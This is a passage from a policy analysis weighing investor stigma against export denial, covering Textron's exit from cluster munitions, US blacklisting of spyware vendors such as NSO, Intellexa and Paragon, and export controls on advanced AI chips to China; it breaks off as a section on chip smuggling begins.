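The best evidence for investor pressure is a note to clients by Carter Copeland, a Barclays analyst, quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*. Copeland wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could bring in new European investors. Conn (2016), in *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment*, reports the campaigners' conclusion that financial pressure had "likely" affected Textron's decision. But Copeland was predicting demand for the shares, so the note is not evidence of what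 the board discussed.

### Lost orders or lost capital?

The timing of Textron's exit fits lost orders better than investor pressure. Norway's fund had excluded the company since 2008 and PAX had named it since 2009, yet it kept making the weapon for years while customers were buying. It stopped in 2016, about a year after the last notified sale and three months after the Saudi suspension. Investor exclusions spread over those years, but nothing in the record suggests a sudden jump in 2016.

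There is also no sign that Textron was short of capital. Its credit ratings were the same in February 2017 as a year earlier, before it announced the exit. It was also buying back its own shares, which a company in need of investors would be unlikely to do. PAX reported in 2016 that 49 financial institutions had about $12.4 billion in Textron. That figure covers the whole conglomerate, and shows how much money was still available to it after seven years of campaigning.

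To end production, investor pressure would have had to outweigh Textron's profit from cluster munitions. Textron reported that the unit that made the weapon brought in 16% of the revenue of its division, Textron Systems, in 2014. That was about $260 million, or 2% of the whole company's revenue. If the unit earned the division's average margin of 9.2%, its profit was roughly $24 million. The unit made other products too, so the profit from cluster munitions was probably lower.

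In mid-2016 Textron's shares were worth about $11 billion. On Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, divestment would have cost the company about half a million dollars a year. A gap as large as the one in *Climate Capitalists* would have cost it about $110 million. To outweigh a profit of $24 million, exclusions had to raise the cost of Textron's share capital by about 0.2 percentage points. Neither estimate is for an arms company, and they are too far apart to show whether the exclusions were that costly.

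Falling orders made any pressure from investors more effective, because a production line that earns nothing is not worth even a small penalty. That pressure may therefore explain why Textron closed the line instead of waiting for export approvals to become easier. But Textron would probably have closed it eventually for lack of orders, and years of exclusion by investors had not been enough to close it while orders lasted.

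Stigma did cause some of the orders to disappear. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International publicised the harm in Yemen, and the White House responded by withholding the weapon from Saudi Arabia, which is a form of capability denial. The stigma worked mainly by changing what the government would allow Textron to sell.

### Companies that left and companies that stayed

Orbital ATK, which made a key component of Textron's CBU-105, told PAX in 2017 that it too had ended production. Textron's exit would have ended this business whatever Orbital ATK's investors thought, so the supplier's exit shouldn't count as a second success for divestment. But it did change the company's interests. Orbital ATK had designed the warhead for a replacement rocket without submunitions, so it could profit from the stigma against cluster munitions. In 2018 it sponsored a report criticising the Trump administration's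 decision to keep older cluster munitions in service.

Some large American arms companies have gone further than their government. When Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, it inherited a contract to test how long stored cluster munitions would last. It gave up that work in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021). Lockheed Martin said in 2020 that it made no cluster munitions as defined by the treaty, which the United States has never accepted. The work was worth very little to companies of this size, and the model in the first section predicts that moderate pressure will succeed in such cases.

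A company could stop producing cluster munitions and still do business related to them. PAX found that Textron still held contracts in 2018 to support the US Air Force's stock and to help India integrate the weapon into its air force. PAX therefore kept Textron's investors in its Hall of Shame.

Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe, moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020, partly to get off investors' exclusion lists. But monitors still find new production in South Korea. The South Korean army still wanted the weapons, and the new company had less to lose by making them because it had no solar panel business to protect.

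State ownership makes suppliers harder for investors to pressure, but it doesn't always protect them. What else a supplier sells, and to whom, may matter more. In Russia, China and North Korea, the government owns the factories and buys their output, so it can finance them from the defence budget and a foreign pension fund has no shares to sell. By contrast, Singapore Technologies Engineering is listed on the stock market and has a large civilian aircraft maintenance business, although Singapore's state investment company is its largest shareholder. It announced in November 2015 that it had stopped making cluster munitions, even though Singapore had not joined the treaty.

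Israel has had both state-owned and publicly traded suppliers. Israel Military Industries, a state-owned company, made cluster munitions until Elbit Systems, which is listed in New York and Tel Aviv, bought it in 2018. Elbit said it would not continue production. By 2020 Israel was reporting that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Production has now resumed at Tomer, another state-owned company.

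Worldwide, the end of production has been much more closely associated with joining the treaty than with divestment. UN News reported in 2025 that eighteen countries had ceased production and that all of them except Argentina were members. Governments closed most of the industry, though investors may have made this easier in some of those countries.

### When governments want the weapon again

Another 18 countries, all outside the treaty, still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the annual report of an international campaign, found new production in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The other nine are Brazil, Egypt, Greece, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States. Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) counted 17 a year earlier. The researchers have since added Ukraine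 after re-examining evidence of a missile test in 2019, so the higher count does not mean a new producer has started up.

The treaty's members have mostly kept to it. Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising the new report, notes no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country since it joined. Forty-two members have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions. But cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the second-highest annual total since the Monitor began counting. At least 927 of them were in Ukraine, where both sides use the weapon. Investors could have done little to prevent most of these casualties, because Russia makes its own cluster munitions and Ukraine has received old American stock.

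The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). President Biden had to waive the 1% rule to send them. No company had to make new ones, because the army already had huge stocks. The most detailed public inventory, from 2004, listed 5.5 million cluster munitions, nearly four times as many as all treaty members have destroyed. Divestment can discourage companies from making more of a weapon, but it doesn't affect existing stocks.

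Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. It was the first country to leave, and at least 47 others criticised the decision or expressed regret. Lithuania has not become a producer. No other member has left, a better record than the Mine Ban Treaty's over the same period. Lithuania's departure still matters to suppliers because it creates a possible customer inside the European Union.

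American demand has changed more. For several years the US Army bought alternatives to its ageing cluster shells. It ordered 3,379 BONUS shells from a company in Sweden for $245 million, and the treaty allows these because each carries only two submunitions. Then, on 30 September 2025, the Defense Department signed a contract with Tomer for the XM1208, an artillery shell that scatters nine submunitions and that the Monitor counts as a cluster munition. The Intercept (2026) revealed the deal the following February and put it at $210 million. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary that the contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million.

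The Pentagon also wants American suppliers. In December 2025 the army asked which US companies could make 30,000 of these shells a year, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. That month the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia was the only other country to vote against it.

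Old stock is moving through private companies too. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies would handle the delivery. Bulgaria is a member of the treaty, so the plan will test whether its government enforces the ban on assistance against a company in its own territory.

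Textron's figures show fairly clearly that demand on this scale weakens financial stigma. If the army ordered the maximum allowed under the three-year Tomer contract, a supplier with Textron Systems' 2014 margin would earn about $25 million a year. Textron's whole weapons unit may have earned roughly that much in 2014, when six years of exclusion by Norway's fund had not persuaded the company to stop making cluster munitions. A government can also reduce a supplier's need to borrow from lenders who object, by paying in advance or guaranteeing several years of orders.

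Investment bans should hold up better than voluntary exclusions, because a Belgian bank must obey the law whatever its customers think of arms makers. But these laws bind only financiers in the countries that passed them, so American banks are free to lend to producers. Campaigners seem to recognise that their leverage is limited. When 36 organisations protested against the Tomer deal in a statement published by FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, they appealed to the US government as the buyer.

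The American companies that gave up cluster munitions did so when their government had stopped ordering new ones, so they have never had to turn down a large domestic contract. New American production could now test whether they would. By September 2026 the Monitor had found plans for such production but no evidence that it had begun.

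## What happened to spyware vendors after governments blacklisted them?

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers. It can read messages, track a phone's owner and switch on the microphone, and the most advanced kinds get in without the owner tapping a link. Police and intelligence agencies use it against terrorists and drug traffickers, but governments have also used it against journalists, political opponents and foreign officials. In 2021 the United States began blacklisting the companies that make it. The best known, Israel's NSO Group, ran short of money and later announced that American investors had bought it. Intellexa, a mostly European group of companies, kept selling spyware. Blacklisting probably hurt both, but there is little sign that it shrank the market.

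Spyware vendors have less other business to protect than Motorola or Textron did, and many sell only surveillance tools. Under the model in the first section, stigma should therefore cut their profits without making them quit. They also need supplies such as servers, software and newly discovered flaws in phones, which governments can try to withhold. The spyware industry is therefore a test of both strategies on the same companies.

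### Seven tools against spyware

| Tool | First used against spyware | What it does | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 2013 | Member states require licences for exports of spyware systems | Denies the product to chosen buyers |
| Entity List | 2021 | American suppliers need a licence to send the vendor goods or software | Denies inputs and adds stigma |
| Limit on US government purchases | 2023 | Federal agencies may not buy spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments are likely to misuse | Stigma, through a lost customer |
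| Visa restrictions | 2024 | The United States can refuse entry to people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse | Stigma against individuals |
| Treasury sanctions | 2024 | Americans may not do business with the people and companies named | Both |
| Lawsuits | 2019 | Technology companies seek damages and court orders | Mostly stigma, through legal costs |
| Pall Mall Process | 2024 | Governments endorse a voluntary code on hacking tools | Stigma, with promises of denial |

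The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) need an export licence. In 2013 its members added systems for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or take control. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that security researchers feared they would need licences for ordinary work, because they use much the same tools to test networks and report flaws. In 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, but they didn't explicitly exempt testing tools.

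A licensing requirement stops an export only if the government refuses the licence. In 2017 European Union governments approved 16 licences for exports in this category and refused 13. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. It is also unclear how the rules apply when a vendor keeps the spyware on its own servers and lets the customer use it over the internet, since the software may never cross a border.

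The Entity List restricts what a vendor can buy, so a listed company may still sell to anyone its own government allows. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), suppliers need a licence to provide NSO or another Israeli vendor, Candiru, with any item subject to US export rules.

Treasury sanctions are much harsher than the Entity List. They freeze any assets the target has under American control and forbid Americans to deal with it, including by investing in it. The Entity List does not ban investment, and American investors later took advantage of this.

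President Biden's executive order of March 2023 limited only the US government's own purchases. Vendors risked losing a very attractive customer, but only if their product posed a significant security risk or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. A vendor could hope to stay acceptable by choosing its clients carefully. The visa policy followed in February 2024. Two months later the State Department applied it to 13 people without naming them, so it may have restricted their travel without doing much harm to their reputations.

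France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in the same month as the visa policy, to agree on rules for the trade in hacking tools. Under its code of practice, published in April 2025, governments should consider the risk of repression before licensing an export and penalise companies and people who behave irresponsibly. By September 2025, 26 countries had endorsed the code, including the United States but not Israel or India. SIPRI counts 43 spyware makers worldwide, of which 16 are in Israel or India and 15 are in the endorsing countries, including nine in Italy.

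### How much the blacklist hurt NSO

NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that researchers have found on the phones of activists and journalists in many countries. In July 2021 Amnesty International and the journalists' group Forbidden Stories published an investigation into the use of Pegasus, and Amazon's cloud business shut down accounts linked to NSO. The US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in early November. Less than three weeks later Moody's cut NSO's credit rating by two steps to Caa2, eight steps below investment grade. Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Spyware Firm NSO Seen at Risk of Default as Sales Drop* (2021) reported that NSO owed about $500 million and that Moody's expected it to keep losing cash after the new American restrictions.

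Moody's also expected the restrictions to slow NSO's sales, although the listing doesn't forbid anyone to buy Pegasus. NSO may have needed American equipment to serve its customers. Foreign governments may also have worried about annoying Washington by signing with a company it had just condemned. This stigma could have hurt NSO more than the loss of any American equipment.

Later that month, Israel's defence ministry cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. This was capability denial, because the government that licenses NSO's exports directly barred sales to many possible customers. The American listing may have prompted the cut, but the two came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects on sales.

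NSO was also in financial trouble before the blacklisting, so the blacklist cannot fully explain what happened to the company. Globes' *Moody's* (2021) reports that NSO had negative cash flow and falling profits in 2020. By June 2021 it had only $29 million in cash, even after using all of its $30 million credit line. That was a month before the Amnesty investigation and five months before the listing. NSO had borrowed heavily, and a company with that much debt can fail after a fairly small loss of sales.

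The listing probably did more harm by making NSO difficult to rescue. In 2022 L3Harris, an American defence contractor, held talks about buying NSO's hacking technology but gave up after the White House objected. NSO was in financial trouble and needed a buyer, and by objecting, the White House also warned other American companies to stay away.

That August NSO replaced its chief executive, cut about 100 jobs and said it would concentrate on selling to NATO members. It was promising to be choosier about its customers, whereas the first section suggested that a spyware company short of money might become less choosy. NSO probably made this promise because it needed to regain the US government's favour more than it needed a few extra contracts. If it kept the promise, the pressure improved its choice of customers without driving it out of business.

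However, NATO membership is a poor test of who can be trusted with spyware. Poland joined in 1999, and a former Polish government used Pegasus against opposition politicians. On 3 December 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had access to data collected with Pegasus, and prosecutors charged nine people in their investigation of the surveillance (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). For years the company has rejected claims that it can see such data.

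### What the WhatsApp case cost

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's system to attack about 1,400 devices. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable, and the following May a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. Paying that much would have been ruinous for a company in NSO's financial condition.

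The judge later decided that the punitive damages were excessive and limited them to nine times the compensation for WhatsApp's actual losses. This cut what NSO owed to $4 million, but the court also barred it from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

The injunction could hurt NSO much more than the damages. NSO owes the damages whether or not it stays in business, but the injunction reduces what its product can earn in future, because government customers want to read people's messages and many people use WhatsApp. NSO told the court that an injunction could put it out of business. It had a strong incentive to exaggerate this, but Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that NSO was appealing against the injunction by May 2026.

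The case also shows that a private company can deny access to a capability when it controls something the capability depends on. The most direct way is to block the attack technically. Suing is slower, but the court order still applies when the vendor finds a new flaw to exploit.

### NSO's American owners

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American investment group had taken control of it. The group had put tens of millions of dollars into a company that was worth about $1 billion in 2019. David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, became NSO's chairman soon afterwards. In May 2026 it was still unclear how far the takeover had gone.

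The new owners had bought a company that American suppliers could not freely supply. NSO had asked to be taken off the Entity List earlier in 2025, but the administration refused, and the company was still listed in May 2026. It had spent close to $8 million on lobbying the US government since 2020, twice what it owed WhatsApp, and researchers think its main aim is to get off the list. This is fairly good evidence that the listing hurts NSO, since a company with so little money probably wouldn't spend it on fighting a listing that had no practical effect.

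NSO also hopes to sell to the American government. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and NSO told the court in the WhatsApp case that future use by an American agency was "reasonably foreseeable". This gives the American government some influence over how NSO behaves. It also gives NSO's owners a reason to spend money persuading the government to change its position, which may cost less than reforming the business.

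Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results against spyware, and that American measures are widely credited with significantly affecting the companies they targeted. Their only cited source for the second point is a 2022 Bloomberg article about NSO. The blacklist does seem to have seriously damaged NSO, but NSO was unusually vulnerable because it had large debts, a famous name and a home government that depends on American goodwill.

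### Intellexa after the sanctions

Intellexa was harder to target because its companies were harder to identify. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes it as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. To put the group on the Entity List in July 2023, the Commerce Department had to name four companies, one each in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

The Treasury followed in March 2024 with its first sanctions over the misuse of commercial spyware, against two people and five companies linked to the group. American officials alleged that customers had targeted more than 50 US government staff around the world with Predator. In September the Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company because, officials said, the group had kept selling spyware after the first round.

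By then, researchers had found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, the security firm Recorded Future found in 2025 that use of Predator seemed to have slowed but had not stopped. One set of servers in Mozambique was active until at least late June. Some of the apparent decline may not be real, because Intellexa changed how it named its web domains and researchers may have lost track of them.

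Sanctions may have slowed Intellexa by making banking and hiring difficult, but public exposure, the Entity List and a criminal case in Greece could have had the same effect. The evidence is enough to show that sanctions did not shut the group down, but not to measure how much business it lost because of them.

On 30 December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the spyware group Intellexa. Merom Harpaz had been a senior executive, Andrea Gambazzi owned a company that processed payments for the group, and Sara Hamou specialised in setting up offshore companies. Bloomberg Law's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) calls this a partial reversal, since the Treasury left Intellexa's companies under sanctions. An American official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group.

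If the executives had left the spyware business, removing them from the sanctions list makes sense, because sanctions give people a reason to leave only if leaving gets them off the list. But the Treasury published no evidence that they had left, so other executives cannot tell from the decision whether they need to quit or only need a good lawyer. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted one of those removed over abuses of Predator. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that hasty removals would suggest to others that attacking Americans has few consequences.

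### Moving to another country

Spyware companies can also escape a country's rules by moving or setting up subsidiaries abroad. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr et al., 2024), a study of the spyware market for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, identified this "jurisdiction hopping" as one of the market's main features. Moving is easier for a software company than for a landmine manufacturer, because its product is code and its most valuable assets are a few skilled programmers. Companies can similarly use foreign subsidiaries to buy access to restricted AI models.

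FinFisher, a German company that sold spyware called FinSpy, reportedly moved its work on intrusion software to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after the arrangement's members agreed to control such software. German authorities still raided the company in 2020. It filed for insolvency in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

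QuaDream, an Israeli company whose founders included former NSO employees, sold its spyware outside Israel through a company in Cyprus called InReach. This arrangement could help it avoid Israeli export rules, but researchers could still examine the infected phones. In April 2023 Microsoft and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published evidence that customers had used the spyware against journalists, politicians and an aid worker. Within days Israeli newspapers reported that QuaDream was closing. It had been struggling for months, so the exposure may only have hastened the closure.

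Many countries have already adopted the same export rules. Bromley and Maletta count at least 64 states that apply the Wassenaar list, including some non-members, and these host 95% of the companies making surveillance tools. A vendor therefore gains more by looking for a country with lenient or overworked officials than by looking for one with no law. This is easier in the European Union, because each member government issues its own export licences and a company doesn't need one to move spyware between member states. It could in principle develop the product in a strict country and export it from a lax one.

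Not every company relocates to avoid export controls. One European maker of network surveillance systems told researchers that the controls had advantages, including the chance of more political and economic support from its own government. An export licence can also make a company in a disreputable trade look respectable, which is partly why human rights groups that want to ban spyware dislike controls.

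Resellers offer vendors another way around the rules. *Mythical Beasts*, the second edition of the Atlantic Council study (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), identified ten in Mexico alone that had sold NSO's Pegasus to government buyers. Some seem to have used contracts that hid both the product and its maker. Blacklisting the maker does little about a reseller that no official knows about, and most of what researchers know about resellers comes from leaks.

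### Did the market shrink?

SIPRI counted 188 companies in 31 countries that were making surveillance tools in August 2025. Of these, 43 companies in 18 countries made spyware. The rest made other tools, such as equipment for tapping phone networks or extracting data from seized phones. A single count cannot show whether blacklisting reduced the number of vendors.

The Atlantic Council's two studies allow an imperfect comparison over time. The first found 435 organisations and people connected to the spyware market up to 2023, and the second found 561 up to 2024. Most of the increase comes from entries that the first study missed, and only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024. The additions also include 55 individuals and only four vendors. The safest conclusion is that the market did not noticeably shrink in the year when the United States used most of its tools against it.

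Demand for spyware appears to have held up better than particular vendors have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking software over the previous decade. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 countries had access to such tools. The two estimates aren't exactly comparable, but neither is evidence that governments are losing interest. When one vendor declines, its customers can go to another, and its programmers can start a new company.

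### Does American investment defeat the policy?

Investors alarmed Graham and colleagues most. The number based in the United States rose from 11 to 31 in a single year, making the country the largest source of investors in their sample. (The first edition counted 12 rather than 11, but the researchers later reclassified one.) Integrity Partners, an American firm, invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after the Commerce Department had put the vendor on the Entity List. Graham and colleagues see a contradiction in American money supporting companies that the US government is trying to weaken.

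As with cluster munitions makers, some investors were willing to own spyware vendors that others avoided. The investment in Candiru was legal because the Entity List does not restrict ownership. Congress or the president could close this gap by extending Treasury sanctions to the blacklisted vendors.

However, the number of investors is a poor measure of how much money they invested, because a fund that buys a small stake counts the same as one that buys a whole company. The 20 new investors also may not have made 20 separate decisions to enter the spyware business, since several investors often take part in one deal.

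Uren (2025), in *Good News*, by contrast, welcomes American ownership. American investors want US government contracts and fear US sanctions, which could destroy the value of their companies. Uren therefore expects them to keep those companies within limits set by Washington, provided Washington explains the limits in advance. An owner in a country that doesn't care about American opinion would be much harder to influence.

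Uren's main example is Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company that makes spyware called Graphite. Paragon built its business around American approval. It reportedly asked for a list of countries it could sell to without American objection, and got one with about 35 names. In late 2024 the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon, and later merged it with REDLattice, another company the firm owned. Israeli newspapers put the price at $500 million or more, many times what NSO's investors paid a year later. NSO's debts and lawsuits explain some of the gap, but the prices support Uren's claim that staying off the blacklist is worth a lot to an owner.

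Paragon was in good standing with the US government, but its spyware was still abused. In early 2025 WhatsApp found that somebody had targeted more than 90 of its users with the spyware, and independent researchers confirmed infections on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy. Paragon reportedly ended its contracts with the Italian government because the government had broken a rule against targeting such people. Uren regards this as responsible, and it compares well with Intellexa's record. However, Paragon acted after the news was public, and Italy was the kind of democratic customer that its screening was meant to favour.

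The US government has used its leverage less impressively. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, and the Biden administration soon paused the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, several months after the Italian cases became public, and closed it out in January 2026. In April ICE's acting director confirmed that the agency had approved the use of spyware but did not name the product. The Department of Homeland Security told reporters that it had no other contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc. This does not rule out dealings with the merged company or purchases through a third party.

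Uren warned that the argument depended on whether the administration cared enough about abuse to make it a priority, and so far it has shown few signs of doing so. American ownership lets the government set conditions, but the Paragon case suggests that a new administration can choose not to. Meanwhile, the vendors receive the investors' money immediately. Graham and colleagues therefore describe events since 2024 better, although Uren's proposal could still work under a government that wanted it to.

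American ownership may also have made Paragon easier for campaigners to pressure. Paragon had no other products to protect when it was independent. AE Industrial owns other aerospace and defence businesses and raises money from large institutions, some of which manage pensions for people who would object to spyware. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that Access Now wrote to four pension funds on 28 September 2026 about their investments in the firm.

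Pension funds usually cannot pull their money out of a private equity fund for years. They can ask questions and refuse to invest in the firm's next fund, which may matter more to the firm. But this pressure would work only if AE Industrial believed that owning Paragon could cost it more in lost investors than Paragon earns. Even then, it might sell Paragon to an owner with less to lose, as arms companies have done with their stigmatised divisions.

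### Where policy stands in late 2026

The American campaign against spyware vendors is weaker than it was in 2024, but still in place. In May 2026 the executive order was still in force, and ICE said it was complying. The Treasury has lifted sanctions on three people, and researchers and campaigners fear that NSO may be the next to benefit. *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026) reports, however, that in September a bipartisan group of three members of Congress asked the Treasury to sanction three hacking companies in India. These companies break into accounts for paying clients instead of selling the tools. Export controls are poorly suited to this, because the hackers may never send any controlled software abroad.

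Stricter export controls are more likely to come from Europe than from the Wassenaar Arrangement. New Wassenaar controls need the agreement of every member, including Russia, and have been harder to pass since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 the European Union for the first time added items to its control list that the international groups had not agreed on, and it may be able to do the same for surveillance tools. Since 2021 its members have been able to require licences for unlisted surveillance products when there is a risk of repression. Four years later, Bromley and Maletta had found no report of any government telling a company it needed a licence under that rule.

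## How well have export controls kept advanced AI chips from China?

American export controls have left China far behind the United States in computing power, but many chips have still got through. China has acquired only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, and almost half the compute Chinese companies use probably comes from smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, revived political support for stricter controls. The government tightened its rules within days, but by 7 December Congress had not passed the defence bill that would write more of them into law.

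### Why chips suit denial

A spyware company can send its product abroad over the internet, but AI chips have to travel by plane or lorry to a building with a very large electricity supply, where inspectors can count them.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

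Denial is more likely to work when there are fewer sources. If each source has a 95% chance of failing to supply the buyer, as in the invented example in the first section, the chance that all of them fail is about 86% with three sources and about 60% with ten. But the number of sources grows after the chips leave the factory, because Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. A Chinese buyer needs only one of these companies to be careless or dishonest.

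### How a control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, which are based on a performance threshold. The bureau calculates each chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The original threshold was 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800.

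A seller needs a licence if the chip is above the threshold and either the destination or the buyer's home country is restricted. The bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules apply even to chips made in Taiwan, because their production depends on American technology.

The seller must also check who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. Under the rules, "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs. But the government still relies on sellers to investigate their customers, even though they could lose a sale because of what they find.

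Enforcement mostly comes after the chips have left. Officials can order audits, put offenders on the Entity List or prosecute them. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China.

### From the first controls to H200 sales

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both the processing threshold and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers legal versions of its chips that had slower connections but were still very useful. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection-speed test, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip. It also blocked sales to companies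 headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Close allies would have had easy access, adversaries almost none, and most other countries quotas. American companies and several allies objected, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

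The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which scores more than three times the original threshold, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials decide on these sales case by case, and they still don't allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling them there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

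### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds controls on rented compute and on five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

| Transaction | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China, or to a company with headquarters there | A licence, with H200s considered case by case |
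| Selling them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is American and the seller reports the sale |
| Supplying a data centre that rents a lot of compute to Chinese companies | A licence, considered case by case, with an exemption for commercial recommendation systems |
| Manufacturing advanced chips for outside designers | The factory must presume that they are restricted AI chips, and designers tied to restricted countries now have fewer ways to show otherwise |

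The limit on renting is strict. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a total score of 12 million for a single data centre or a group of linked ones, equal to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations of one of the largest training runs. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would work well for running finished models but be little use for training one large model.

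Data centres that already rented out more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had exploited for years.

The controls still have gaps. The exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, covers chips that can also train a language model, so someone must check how the customer uses them. Chinese-owned companies inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is on the Entity List.

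### How much compute China has

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has produced much of the evidence on what the controls achieved. It used customs records to track chips leaving Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relied more on weaker chips. On those figures, the average chip in China does about half as much computing as the average chip elsewhere.

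The gap is similar among the largest data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes about sixty from Epoch AI's July count, of which China had three. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a site Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

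The controls caused only part of this gap. American technology companies spend far more than Chinese ones on data centres and would have bought most of the world's AI chips anyway. But lower spending doesn't explain why China's chips are so much weaker on average, since Chinese companies have paid smugglers and foreign data-centre owners for access to better ones. Customs records can also understate China's share, because they show a shipment's declared destination rather than who ended up using the chips.

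### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. Researchers and reporters have tried several ways of estimating parts of it.

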